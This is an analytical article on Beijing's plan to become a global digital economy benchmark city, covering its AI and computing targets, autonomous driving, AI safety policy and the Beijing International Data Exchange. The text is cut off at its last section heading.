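# Beijing's plan to become a global benchmark city for the digital economy, and the place of AI in it

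## What the plan is and who carries it out

On 2 August 2021 the city government of Beijing released a plan to make the Chinese capital a "global digital economy benchmark city" by 2030, with interim goals for 2022 and 2025. A benchmark city is one that serves as a model and yardstick for other cities' digital economies. The plan covers roads, hospitals, factories, government offices and housing estates as well as the technology industry, and it treats artificial intelligence, computing power and data as inputs to the city's growth and administration. Chinese policy classes data as a "factor of production" alongside land, labour and capital, which means organisations can own, price and trade it.

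The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (the bureau), the city's department for industry and digital technology, does much of the administrative work. Two statistical terms matter for judging the plan's results. Digital economy value added is the part of the city's GDP that statisticians attribute to digital industries and to the use of digital technology in other industries, so it includes some of the output of banks and car plants. The core digital industries include only firms that make or sell digital products and services, such as electronics, software and internet services.

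The Beijing Municipal Government has since published a successor, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, a digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030. It keeps the 2030 goal and adds another, to become a "global intelligent economy benchmark city".

### Where the goal came from

The phrase "benchmark city" predates the plan. It appears in the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市促进数字经济创新发展行动纲要（2020-2022 年）*, an action outline for promoting the digital economy between 2020 and 2022. The outline's nearer aim was to make Beijing a pilot and demonstration zone for the rest of China, with becoming a benchmark city a more distant aim.

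On 27 January 2021 the municipal people's congress, the city's legislature, approved the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标纲要* (2021), the outline of the city's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025. One chapter has the benchmark-city goal as its title. The outline also includes several schemes that reappeared in the August plan, including a data exchange, a city-wide system of identity codes and large trial zones for self-driving cars. The August plan expanded the chapter into a separate document with dated stages and named projects.

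The city released the plan at the first Global Digital Economy Conference, whose theme was building a benchmark city. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *First Global Digital Economy Conference Kicks off in Beijing* (2021), the speakers included the heads of China's national internet regulator and its industry ministry. Mayor Chen Jining presided, and Cai Qi, the city's party secretary and a member of the national Politburo, gave the main address. (In a Chinese city the party secretary outranks the mayor.) Cai promised to present a "Beijing model" of digital development and to help write international rules and standards for the digital field.

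### What "benchmark" means

Cai's two promises correspond to two senses of "benchmark". In the first, a benchmark city is one of the best. The English text of the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan of Beijing Municipality for Accelerating the Development of Benchmark City* (2024) places Beijing "among the world's leading cities in the digital economy" by 2025. The city also hopes to attract more than 30 percent of the world's top 100 digital "benchmark enterprises" by market value. The plan also applies "benchmark" to factories, industries and projects, where it usually just means "exemplary".

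In the other sense, which is closer to the English word "benchmark", the city supplies the measures and rules by which people judge digital economies, including its own. The plan provides for an index of benchmark cities that would score digital infrastructure, the valuation of data assets, the capacity to trade data, the size and structure of the digital economy, and the use of digital technology. The city would set up research institutions to compare major cities and publish the index with an annual white paper. Beijing was also to have a leading role in making international standards by 2030.

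A city could reach either position without the other. Pursuing both makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the government sponsoring the index is also being ranked by it. A high place in such an index is weaker evidence than the same place in a ranking by someone with no stake in the result.

### Goals, stages and projects

The plan groups its aims under six "highlands", fields in which Beijing should stand above other cities within five to ten years:

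- Urban digital transformation, through infrastructure that produces usable data from the day it opens.
- International allocation of data, through a very large data platform.
- Incubation of new digital industries, such as digital travel, health, finance and energy services.
- Digital technology, with breakthroughs in fields such as chips, algorithms, quantum science and brain-computer interfaces.
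- Digital governance, with methods for running a megacity that other Chinese cities could adopt.
- International cooperation, covering digital trade, data flows across borders and common standards.

The plan's three stages have dates but mostly vague goals. By 2022 the city was to improve its infrastructure and strengthen its standing as a *national* benchmark. By 2025 it was to have a complete digital industry chain and a digital economy worth about 50 percent of GDP. For 2030 the plan describes comprehensive digital governance, "vast amounts" of globally circulating data and a digital share of GDP that keeps rising. The 50 percent share is the only figure in the three stages, so an official could declare the 2022 and 2030 goals met on almost any reasonable record. Other parts of the plan set more specific targets, such as 1,000 kilometres of road with equipment for connected vehicles by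 the end of 2025.

Six lead projects were to make the aims concrete:

- A digital city operating system: a shared software base for sensors, AI models and 5G applications, with a unique code for every person, object and event.
- An urban supercomputing centre, to bring the city's data and computing power together.
- The Beijing International Data Exchange, a marketplace for data.
- Full-scale autonomous driving, in which roadside equipment and cloud systems support driverless taxis, buses and lorries.
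- A cross-system digital medical centre, to link health records while protecting privacy.
- Digital communities, with the large residential areas of Huilongguan and Tiantongyuan as the pilot.

### A plan, not a law

An implementation plan like this one states goals and tasks for the city's departments, its districts and the state-backed bodies that work with them. It took a different route to publication from a law. According to *北京市经济和信息化局2021年市政府重点任务及民生实事二季度落实情况* (2021), the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's report on its second-quarter tasks, the draft passed the municipal party committee's finance and economics commission, the executive meeting of the city government, and the party's standing committee. Approval at that level weighs heavily on officials, but it does not give residents or firms anything to enforce in court.

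Consistent with that status, the plan has no penalties and no budget. The city promised separate local legislation on data ownership, data trading, cross-border data flows and platform monopolies. Where existing rules hinder a new product, the plan relies on pilots, including regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that let firms test a product under relaxed or special rules. It names autonomous driving, high-precision maps, radio spectrum, blockchain and AI applications as the fields for these pilots.

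The plan's targets are also less binding than they look. Chinese plans distinguish expected targets, which are forecasts that policy should support, from binding targets, which are obligations on government. In its five-year outline, the Beijing Municipal Government marked 13 indicators as expected and 12 as binding. Growth of the digital economy, at about 7.5 percent a year, is an expected target, while the binding ones include a ceiling of 23 million on the resident population and a cap on water use. The August plan does not label its figures either way, but its headline figure for the digital economy's share of GDP looks like an expected target. The city had already lowered its target for that share, since the 2021 plan sought a smaller share for 2025 than the 2020 outline had sought for 2022.

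The successor plan explicitly separates expected figures, which are forecasts, from binding ones, which the city has a duty to meet. The Beijing Municipal Government again treats the digital share of GDP as expected. One binding figure requires existing data centres to cut their power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the power a centre draws to the power its computers use, from 1.40 to below 1.35.

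### Who coordinates the work

The plan provides for coordination through a dedicated task force, a list of policies and tasks, and a technology roadmap that officials would keep updating. It does not specify who would chair the task force or which department would house its office.

In its task report for the third quarter of 2021, *北京市经济和信息化局2021年市政府重点任务及民生实事三季度落实情况*, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology describes a "two-level" structure for carrying out the plan, one level at the city and one at the bureau, as basically in place. That would fit a common Chinese arrangement in which a senior leader heads the coordinating body and one department does its daily work, and the bureau is the obvious candidate for that department. This is an inference, because neither quarterly report identifies the person at the top or places the task force's office inside the bureau.

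The bureau's own role is much easier to trace. It drafted the plan and helped prepare the conference, sending city leaders a progress report on 11 May 2021. Two days after the release, Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing releases blueprint for building itself into benchmark city of digital economy* (2021) carried a bureau official's account of the research priorities. The following May, Xinhua's *Beijing releases action plan for promoting digital economy* (2022) described further measures, again with the bureau as its source. Yuan's *Beijing sets out digital economy evolution* (2025) reported quarterly growth figures that Liu Weiliang, one of the bureau's deputy directors, supplied in July 2025.

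The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology continued to report on the benchmark city after the city reorganised its departments in 2024. Its yearbook of the city's industry, *北京工业年鉴 2025* (2025), counts the project among that year's achievements in the bureau's own field. The city shares the credit more widely at its press conferences. At the one in February 2026, it credited all districts and departments with the results, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks Second Globally in 2025 Digital Economy Benchmark City Evaluation* (2026).

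### How a task moves through the system

Each year the mayor delivers a government work report, and officials break it into numbered tasks. The bureau's two quarterly reports from 2021 list each task that concerns it, the municipal units responsible, and progress to date. Task 68 for 2021 was to draw up and implement an action outline for the digital economy and to build internationally competitive digital industries. The bureau was the only unit responsible for the task, and the benchmark-city plan was its main result by the end of June.

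Several units shared responsibility for most of the related work. The table gives a selection from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's reports for the second and third quarters. The unit listed first usually leads.

| Task in 2021 | Responsible units | Progress by the third-quarter report |
|---|---|---|
| Digital economy outline (task 68) | The bureau alone | Two-level structure basically in place; conference held |
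| 6,000 new 5G base stations, with faster fixed broadband (task 53) | The bureau, the communications administration, the cyberspace office | 6,435 new stations |
| Autonomous driving zone (task 63) | The bureau, the Economic-Technological Development Area, the transport commission, the police | Equipment on 12.1 km of city road and 10 km of expressway |
| Data security and cross-border pilots (task 56) | The cyberspace office, the bureau | Data classification guide complete; trials with selected firms |
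| Digital trade pilot zones (task 27) | The commerce bureau, the bureau, the cyberspace office, the intellectual property office, three districts | Draft rules out for comment; more than ten firms sounded out |
| Model uses of technology in city services (task 85) | The science commission, the bureau | 1,131 categories of government data shared with the Huilongguan and Tiantongyuan area |

The bureau oversees the digital economy as a whole, but it shares responsibility for roads with the transport commission and the police. It is secondary to the cyberspace office on data security and to the commerce bureau on digital trade. State-owned companies also do some of the work. For example, a municipal financial group founded the company behind the data exchange, with the bureau's support.

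The reports also give a fair idea of how much an outsider can check. Task 53 had a numerical target for new stations, and the reported count rose from 3,700 in the second-quarter report to 6,435 in the third, past the year's target. Task 68 had no numerical target, and its third-quarter entry on the plan records only that the various strands of work had made "phased progress", which would be hard to disprove. The bureau was reporting on its own work in both cases.

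The city prepared legislation alongside the plan. In mid-April 2021, before the plan was public, the bureau sent the municipal justice bureau a formal proposal for a set of Digital Economy Promotion Regulations. By the third-quarter report, city leaders had agreed to the proposal, and the bureau had only to help the justice bureau speed up the drafting. The Beijing Municipal Government's digital economy portal now lists the Regulations among its policies. Because they are local legislation, they can give departments legal duties, which the plan cannot do.

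### The districts

Districts also wrote their own plans, and three from 2022 show how they adapted the city's plan. Xicheng, a central district with many state companies owned by the central government, aimed to become a "demonstration area" of the benchmark city. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation* (2022) of Xicheng's plan describes a focus on digital finance and digital culture, with stages for 2023, 2025 and 2030 and six model projects. Xicheng also used the city's term "highlands", but named three, fewer than the city did.

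Shunyi, which contains Beijing Capital International Airport, built its plan around a "Digital Airport" and cross-border trade. Its goals for 2025, in the Beijing Municipal Government's *[Interpretation] Shunyi District's Implementation Plan for Building a Benchmark City* (2022), are easier to count than the city's: 3,500 5G base stations, 50 leading digital firms and 100 smart-manufacturing upgrades. Both districts also aimed for the digital economy to make up about half of GDP or more by 2025, close to the city-wide figure. Because a financial centre and an airport district have very different economies, higher authorities probably set this target with little regard to local estimates.

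The sub-centre in Tongzhou, where the city has been moving its offices, wrote an action plan for 2022 to 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Policy Interpretation* (2024) lists the goals: ten firms worth more than 1 billion yuan each, 80 specialised smaller firms, core digital industries of 5.5 billion yuan and 30 practical applications. The plan spreads 28 demonstration projects over four areas, including the government office district and the cultural tourism zone. Tongzhou was also to have its own special task force and better statistical methods for measuring the results.

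## AI and computing power in the plan

The 2021 plan has no chapter on AI. Its research section covers 6G mobile networks, quantum computing, algorithms, blockchain, and the combination of biology with information technology. Most of the AI tasks come under algorithms, and others appear in the passages on hospitals, roads and city offices.

The plan sets ambitious research tasks but gives no dates for them. The Beijing Municipal Government called for models with trillions of parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns), including Chinese-language models and multimodal ones, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also called for Chinese AI chips and deep learning frameworks, the software libraries for building and training models. American products dominated both markets. The government's stated aim was an "independent" base of AI hardware and software.

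The parameter goal was easier than it sounds, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021, two months before the plan came out. Coverage of the Beijing Municipal Government's AI white paper for 2022 still described it as the largest model in the world. But a parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model works, and Wudao 2.0 used only some of its parameters for any given input.

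Of the lead projects, the city operating system and the urban supercomputing centre rely most on AI. The operating system was to collect data from cameras, toll gates, ticket barriers and 3D scanners and run shared AI models on the data, so that departments would not each need their own. The supercomputing centre was to train models on pooled city data, and smaller computers near the cameras and traffic lights would then run them.

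Neither name appears in the 2026 plan, though much of the work continues. The Beijing Municipal Government now builds its city software around three platforms: Jingtong for residents and firms, Jingban for officials, and Jingzhi for analysis and decisions. It also plans a generative AI assistant for government staff. The closest equivalent to the supercomputing centre is probably a site in Chaoyang district. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) describes the site as combining AI computing equipment with "trusted data spaces" for sharing data under controls.

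### Later AI policies

Over the next five years the city issued a series of narrower policies. The first, a layout for AI computing from 2021 to 2023, came out on 9 September 2021, less than six weeks after the plan. In its third-quarter task report, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology listed the layout under frontier research rather than under the benchmark-city task. The Beijing Municipal Government's data-centre plan of April 2021, *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）*, names the benchmark city as its purpose. It aimed to make Beijing an AI computing hub by 2023 by closing outdated data centres, merging scattered ones and building new ones for AI.

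In 2023 the focus moved to large models. The city released a plan to become a global source of AI innovation by 2025, along with a set of measures for general-purpose AI. The consultation draft of the plan, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, acknowledged that the sector depended on others for some core technologies and included a task for AI to support the benchmark city. The official English summary of the final text, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), titles the matching task "Support smart city growth" and does not mention the benchmark city.

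A computing plan for 2024 to 2027 followed in April 2024. It sought 45 exaflops (45,000 petaflops) of AI computing by 2025, according to China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*. It also sought the ability to build AI data centres entirely from technology under Chinese control by 2027, a goal the city could meet while still running imported chips. A scheme for upgrading older data centres under this plan, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, lists support for the benchmark city among its purposes. The scheme aims to bring average power usage effectiveness below 1.35 by 2027. The 2026 plan has the same threshold for 2030.

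The "AI+" plan of July 2024 was mainly about putting models to use, and its preamble mentions the benchmark-city goal. The plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), set targets of three to five domestically controlled foundation models, 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 successful applications by the end of 2025. The city would cover part of the cost of major projects, up to 50 million yuan each.

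The "AI+" plan extended the 2021 tasks in medicine and research. The 2021 medical tasks included AI-assisted diagnosis, surgical robots and health management through a personal QR code. By 2024 the city had proposed a shared "Beijing Doctor" model platform and wanted to upgrade internet hospitals, which treat patients online, into "AI hospitals". For research, the 2021 text proposed large scientific databases and AI help with new drugs and materials. The current version, in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research* (2026), has 18 tasks for 2026 to 2028, including autonomous laboratories.

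Beijing announced its most recent general AI policy, a two-year action plan, on 5 January 2026. Wang (2026) described the plan's nine lines of action and its aim of a "global AI innovation highland", but did not mention the benchmark city. The main economic goal is to bring the core AI industry past 1 trillion yuan in about two years. Wang put the industry at an expected 450 billion yuan for 2025, well above the 300 billion in the 2023 draft. The goal for 2026 is over 550 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), so the industry would need to grow by roughly 80 percent the following year to reach 1 trillion.

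Beijing's AI policy has its own documents and coordinating group, and only some of the documents mention the benchmark city. This makes it hard to credit the 2021 plan with the city's AI results. Large models would probably have drawn money and attention in Beijing after 2022 even without the plan.

### The computing target

The 2021 plan has one figure for computing: 3,000 gigaflops for each resident, with no deadline. A gigaflops is a billion calculations a second, and a million gigaflops make a petaflops. Beijing has about 21.8 million residents, so the target works out as

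21.8 million × 3,000 gigaflops = 65.4 billion gigaflops = 65,400 petaflops.

Beijing had a total of over 60,000 petaflops of computing power at the end of 2025, according to the municipal government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (2026). That is about 2,750 gigaflops a person, or 8 percent short of the target. The gap is small enough that whether Beijing met the target depends on what one counts.

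Numerical precision alone could change the result. A chip can store each number in 64, 32 or 16 bits, and it does far more calculations a second with the shorter formats. Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip in 2021, has a peak rating of 19.5 teraflops (thousands of gigaflops) at 64 bits and 312 at 16 bits. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets separate targets for general computing at 32 bits, AI computing at 16 and supercomputing at 64, which avoids the problem. Beijing's target and its reported total have no stated precision.

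The Beijing Municipal Government's total also includes capacity in the surrounding Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region and in Inner Mongolia, and it did not publish a breakdown by location. The 2021 plan partly supports counting this capacity, since it proposed drawing on computing power from energy-rich areas. But if even a tenth of the 60,000 petaflops is outside the city, the figure for Beijing proper falls to about 2,480 gigaflops a person.

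Not all of the installed capacity is in use. China Daily reported in January 2026 that overall utilisation had risen above 85 percent, helped by more than 700 million yuan in computing subsidies since 2023. If that rate applied to all 60,000 petaflops, about 51,000 would be in use.

The city's figures also do not add up. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City” with Core Industries* put AI computing alone at more than 33,000 petaflops by 2024, and the government later reported 38,000 petaflops of new AI computing in 2025. Together these make more than 71,000 petaflops, but the government gave the total for all computing as 60,000. Retired machines or a change in which sites count could explain the gap of more than 11,000 petaflops. Without an explanation, the total cannot show whether the city missed its target by 5,400 petaflops.

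Construction of the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform began in September 2023, and by March 2024 it had a cluster of 3,500 petaflops. Beijing Daily (2025) reported that it had reached 10,000 petaflops a year later and described it as suitable for training trillion-parameter models.

The city aims to have about 200,000 petaflops of computing power by 2027, or some 9,200 gigaflops a person, three times the 2021 target. Much of this will be far from Beijing. China Daily described large clusters in Hebei and Tianjin and computing power supplied from Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and Qinghai, the last more than 1,000 kilometres away. Distance matters less for training a model, which takes weeks or months, than for services that must respond at once. The Beijing Municipal Government has set maximum network delays of 1 millisecond within the city, 3 for the surrounding area and 5 for the west.

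### Chips and US export controls

A petaflops total also doesn't show who made the chips. In 2024 the city offered to subsidise firms that bought Chinese-made graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. In its January 2026 action plan, the Beijing Municipal Government set a goal of a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips. It also supported test platforms for domestic hardware and FlagOS, open-source software that helps models run on chips from different makers.

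US export controls have made these efforts more urgent. Since October 2022, fourteen months after the 2021 plan came out, the US has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China.

The controls limit how much capacity Beijing can add with American chips, though they do not reduce what it has already installed. To reach 200,000 petaflops by 2027, the city will probably need many more domestic chips, including some good enough to train leading models. The 2021 plan treated Chinese chips as a research goal, but they now affect how much computing power the city's model developers can get.

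### Counting models

Beijing also often cites its number of large models. In January 2024 the mayor, Yin Yong, said the city had about half of the generative AI models open to the public in China, according to a news report carried in Ximalaya's *英语新闻丨Beijing aims to be exemplar of digital ec(1)* (2024). In July 2025 Yuan put the number at 132, or 35 percent of the national total. By January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government counted 209 registered models, nearly 30 percent of the national total.

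Beijing's number of registered models rose while its share of the national total fell. Judging by the percentages, there were about 380 models nationwide in mid-2025 and about 700 half a year later, so the number outside Beijing roughly doubled while Beijing's grew by 58 percent. Beijing still has more registered models than any other Chinese city, according to party secretary Yin Li's speech at the 2026 Global Digital Economy Conference, as reported in Qianlong's *2026全球数字经济大会在京开幕 尹力傅华致辞 殷勇主持* (2026).

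Registration is more a licence to operate than a mark of quality. National rules in force since August 2023 require a company that offers generative AI to the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A small customer-service model counts the same towards the total as one of the best models in the country. The total shows how many developers have cleared the process, which is useful for judging the size of the industry, but not how capable their models are or whether anyone uses them.

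### Autonomous driving

Autonomous driving is the lead project with the clearest physical results. In December 2021 the bureau named it and the data exchange as the two major scenarios for the benchmark city, according to *Major Scenarios for Building Beijing into a Benchmark City for Digital Economy* (Cao, 2021). The aim was large-scale operation at Level 4, where a car drives itself without human supervision in a defined area or set of conditions.

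A self-driving car normally relies on its own cameras, radar and laser sensors, which cannot see round a corner or through a lorry. Beijing adds roadside sensors that detect vehicles and pedestrians and send the information over a fast wireless network to a cloud platform. The platform combines it with detailed maps and traffic data and sends the car warnings or advice, while the car still does the steering and braking. Under the 2021 plan, the Beijing Municipal Government was to finish five supporting systems by 2022: vehicles, roads, cloud, networks and maps.

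The first stage equipped only about 22 kilometres of road. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology reported that it had also changed the rules in the trial zone, lifting a ban on rush-hour tests, accepting test results from other cities and issuing China's first detailed rules for driverless delivery vehicles.

The target of 1,000 kilometres of connected road by the end of 2025 was far above the earlier level, and later figures use different units. The Beijing Municipal Government reports that 600 square kilometres had the basic functions in 2025 and aims for 2,260 by 2030, which would cover everything inside the Sixth Ring Road. It also aims for more than 7,000 equipped junctions. It is unclear from these figures whether the city reached 1,000 kilometres, because an area cannot be converted into a length of road without knowing which streets have sensors.

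Test vehicles had driven more than 48 million kilometres by the end of 2025, the most in China, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Mileage is good evidence of activity, but judging safety also requires the number of crashes, how often a human took over, and how much of the driving was in heavy traffic.

The project also carries a technical risk. If cars learn to drive well with their own sensors, they won't need much of the expensive roadside equipment, although it could still help to time traffic lights. The city seems to have hedged against this in its 2024 "AI+" plan. In the CSET translation, the plan keeps the combined system of vehicle, road and cloud but adds research on "single-vehicle intelligence", which does not need the roadside equipment.

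### The "intelligent economy"

The 2026 plan makes AI much more central. Its new goal of a "global intelligent economy benchmark city" is a first for Beijing, according to Beijing Daily's *2030年北京建成全球数字经济标杆城市* (2026). The new goal is worded more weakly than the older one, since Beijing is to *complete* the digital economy benchmark city by 2030 and, on that basis, *strive to build* the intelligent one. No figure defines when the new goal would count as met.

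The Beijing Municipal Government did set numerical targets for parts of it:

| Indicator | 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per kilowatt-hour | 5 million | 20 million |
| Robots per 10,000 people | No figure | 100 |
| Schools using AI | 87.7% | 95% |
| Online medical consultations a year | 2.616 million | 6 million |

A token is a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, often part of a word. The token target rewards efficiency, but a city can produce more tokens from the same electricity by using smaller, weaker models as well as better chips. Officials are aware that volume is a crude measure. Zhang Jinrui, who heads the bureau's digital industry division, told Beijing Daily that the city would develop ways to assess token quality and deal with idle use and opaque pricing. Beijing already subsidises tokens through vouchers, and Zhang said that a separate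 action plan for the "token economy" was coming.

The robot target implies about 218,000 machines at the current population. Unlike the city's 2021 aim of being a world leader in robots per 10,000 people, it is specific enough for an outsider to check. The plan also calls for deploying 100,000 or more robots in factories, city management and everyday services. The Beijing Municipal Government repeats the aim of being able to build clusters of 100,000 AI chips and requires new AI data centres to run entirely on green electricity.

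### Safety

The 2021 plan has no separate scheme for risks from AI. The Beijing Municipal Government promised "inclusive and cautious" regulation, a standard Chinese phrase for giving new products room to develop while watching for problems. The passage containing this promise deals mostly with platform monopolies, data handling and consumer protection. The plan's regulatory sandboxes cover AI applications, but they are mainly a way to relax rules.

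The Beijing Municipal Government gave more attention to AI safety in 2023. Its measures included research on making AI systems robust, explainable, fair and safe. It also encouraged safety assessments and algorithm filing, and provided for experts to check the ethics reviews of high-risk research.

The Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 plan keeps ethics review and the registration of generative AI services. It adds a laboratory where specialists would attack AI systems and practise defending them, with a test range for models. It also adds a system for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies such as a model failure or a loss of computing power. The city also plans local AI legislation and promises to protect the public's right to know about algorithmic decisions and to appeal against them. The plan still places "inclusive and prudent" regulation in the section on supporting innovation.

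Some of what the city counts as AI safety work is censorship, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in AI policy it often extends to control of content. The 2024 "AI+" plan, in CSET's translation, has the party's cyberspace office and the police build a large model for "content security" that automatically reviews text, images and video.

Much of the newer programme has yet to be implemented, though registration is under way, as the model counts show. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) reports that a centre opened in the western district of Mentougou on 1 March 2026 to test data and AI systems, assess risks and develop standards. The 2026 plan, which came six months later, does not say whether the new laboratory will be part of this centre. The plan also sets no date for the laboratory or the AI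 legislation, and none of its 12 headline indicators measures AI safety.

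## Data as an asset to be pooled and traded

Beijing has spent years moving out its "non-capital functions", activities such as wholesale markets and some manufacturing that a national capital can do without. The 2021 plan names data as the new driving force that should keep the city growing as these activities leave. Data suits a city with a ceiling on its population because it needs little land and few workers, though it does need a good deal of electricity. Many firms can also use the same dataset without using it up.

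The Communist Party's leadership classed data as a factor of production in October 2019. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) reports that officials thought too much data sat unused in government departments, state companies and private platforms, and that a supervised market would move it to those who could use it. In 2016 Premier Li Keqiang said that government bodies held more than 80 percent of China's data. Beijing therefore had to open up its own records as well as persuade companies to sell theirs.

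Data is awkward to own because a buyer can't really give back a copy, and several parties may have a claim to the same record, such as the passenger, the driver and the platform in a taxi ride. In December 2022 the central authorities mostly set aside the question of ownership and divided the rights in data into three that different parties can hold: the right to possess it, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it.

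### One dataset through the chain

The 2021 plan describes a series of steps for data, from collection through registration, valuation and trade to use. One dataset, ASMART, has completed most of these steps. Beijing Capital Eco-Environment Protection Group, a listed water company, developed it as a set of model data on wastewater plants. The credit-rating agency Dagong outlines the dataset's progress in *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (2026).

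The company registered ASMART at the Beijing International Data Exchange. Registration gives the holder a certificate to show to buyers, auditors and banks. Since February 2026 the exchange has offered two certificates through one procedure, one for the rights in the data and the other for its valuation and accounting treatment.

Valuing data is harder. An accountant can use what the data cost to produce, the income it should bring in, or the price of similar data. The last method needs comparable sales, and there are few, according to Ding's *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market*, published by the business publication Caixin. Most companies use cost. In its 2024 accounts, the water company recorded a combined value of 1.052 million yuan for ASMART and a second dataset, on business water use in the city of Ma'anshan. If the company followed the usual practice, that figure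 reflects what it spent and gives little indication of what a buyer would pay.

Dagong reports that ASMART has since won outside orders, but does not specify the buyers, the prices or how the buyers used the data. Sales and use are therefore hard to check even for a showcase dataset.

Some companies register data mainly to borrow against it. Rockontrol, another listed company, used registered data as security for a loan on the order of 10 million yuan. By the end of 2025, 27 listed companies in Beijing had put data on their balance sheets, the most of any Chinese city or province. But Sheng Jing, who manages data asset innovation at the exchange, told Ding that after lending against data, lenders have little means of tracking whether it has lost its relevance or gone elsewhere. In 2026 regulators paused new filings for securities backed by data assets because they were concerned that indebted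 local government companies were using the securities to get around borrowing limits.

### The exchange

The exchange is slightly older than the plan. Its founder, Beijing Financial Holdings Group, registered the operating company on 31 March 2021. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology had the group work with Chaoyang district to convert an existing commodities exchange into the new one. By mid-2021, an associated trading alliance had nearly 40 members.

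A "data product" on such an exchange can be a file, a subscription or a service that answers queries. A lender might pay each time it checks a company's record, without receiving the database. The datasets companies have registered in Beijing include motion-capture recordings for training humanoid robots, difficult pathology cases and a catalogue of objects in orbit.

Chinese data exchanges first tried to earn their income from commission. They then moved into paid services such as valuation, anonymisation and compliance advice, according to He and Arcesati, although the 2022 national guidelines later pushed much of that work towards outside specialists. Beijing's exchange still seems to be widening its services. In March 2026 it began offering a package for AI datasets, covering everything from planning and construction to testing and sale. It is unclear how much of its income comes from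 services rather than commission.

The published figures show growth, but the measures change:

| Date | Participants | Products | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 333 | 1,253 | 1,774 contracts; 773 million data calls |
| End of 2024 | No comparable figure | Over 3,000 | Nearly 10 billion yuan in total |
| April 2026 | No comparable figure | Over 3,600 | Over 17 billion yuan in total |

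The 2022 figures come from Du's *北京迈向全域场景开放智慧城市2.0阶段* (2022), and the 2024 figures come from Beijing Daily's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). Dagong took the latest figures from the Chaoyang district government.

The 2022 figures do not include the value of the trade. A call is a single automated request, and the 773 million calls average about 436,000 for each of the 1,774 contracts, so a few customers running routine checks could account for most of the activity. Some listed products may never have been sold.

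The later totals imply about 7 billion yuan of trade in the 16 months to April 2026, or some 5 billion a year. The National Data Administration estimated that the whole Chinese data market was worth over 160 billion yuan in 2024, according to *China's Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year* (2025). These figures don't show how many deals would have happened without the exchange, which matters most for judging whether it has created a market.

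### Whether exchanges attract real trade

Outside researchers have mostly been unimpressed by China's data exchanges. The first opened in 2015 in the southwestern city of Guiyang and hoped to reach 20 billion yuan in annual trade, but as of 2020 it was handling less than 5 million yuan. More than 30 exchanges from the first wave disappointed because firms lacked the incentive and legal certainty to sell valuable data through an intermediary, according to MERICS's *China activates data in the national interest*. In 2021 exchanges handled only 2 percent of China's data trade, and buyers and sellers arranged the rest directly.

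Beijing's exchange belongs to a second wave of data exchanges, which have closer state supervision and clearer laws than the first. By mid-2023, the exchanges in Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan in trade, and the national volume of trade on exchanges doubled in 2024. But He and Arcesati found that most of the active buyers and sellers on the exchanges they surveyed appeared to be state-owned or to have strong government connections.

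Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, are more critical. They found little genuine trade, and some exchanges that padded their figures or inflated them with deals transferred from elsewhere. They attribute the weak trade to the nature of data, which is usually exchanged as part of a larger business deal, varies from one dataset to the next, and is easy to copy. Sellers also know far more about the data than buyers do. Exchanges do little to solve these problems, and existing intermediaries already do some of an exchange's work.

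Fu and Zheng studied exchanges in many parts of China, so their findings do not show that Beijing inflated its own totals. Seventeen billion yuan is also far more than Guiyang reached in its early years. Still, if much of that sum comes from deals that state-owned firms would have made anyway, the exchange has only added registration and a compliance check to those deals. These are useful, but they are much less than the plan promised.

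Beijing has responded to the problem with more policy but has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter. In early 2025 the exchange planned to bring in large state companies and internet firms and to focus on health, transport and public services, according to Beijing Daily. The Beijing Municipal Government now wants to make the exchange the core hub of a single national data market. This may partly be an effort to help the exchange survive, since national policy in 2026 calls for strictly limiting the number of exchanges and merging them where suitable.

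### Using data without seeing it

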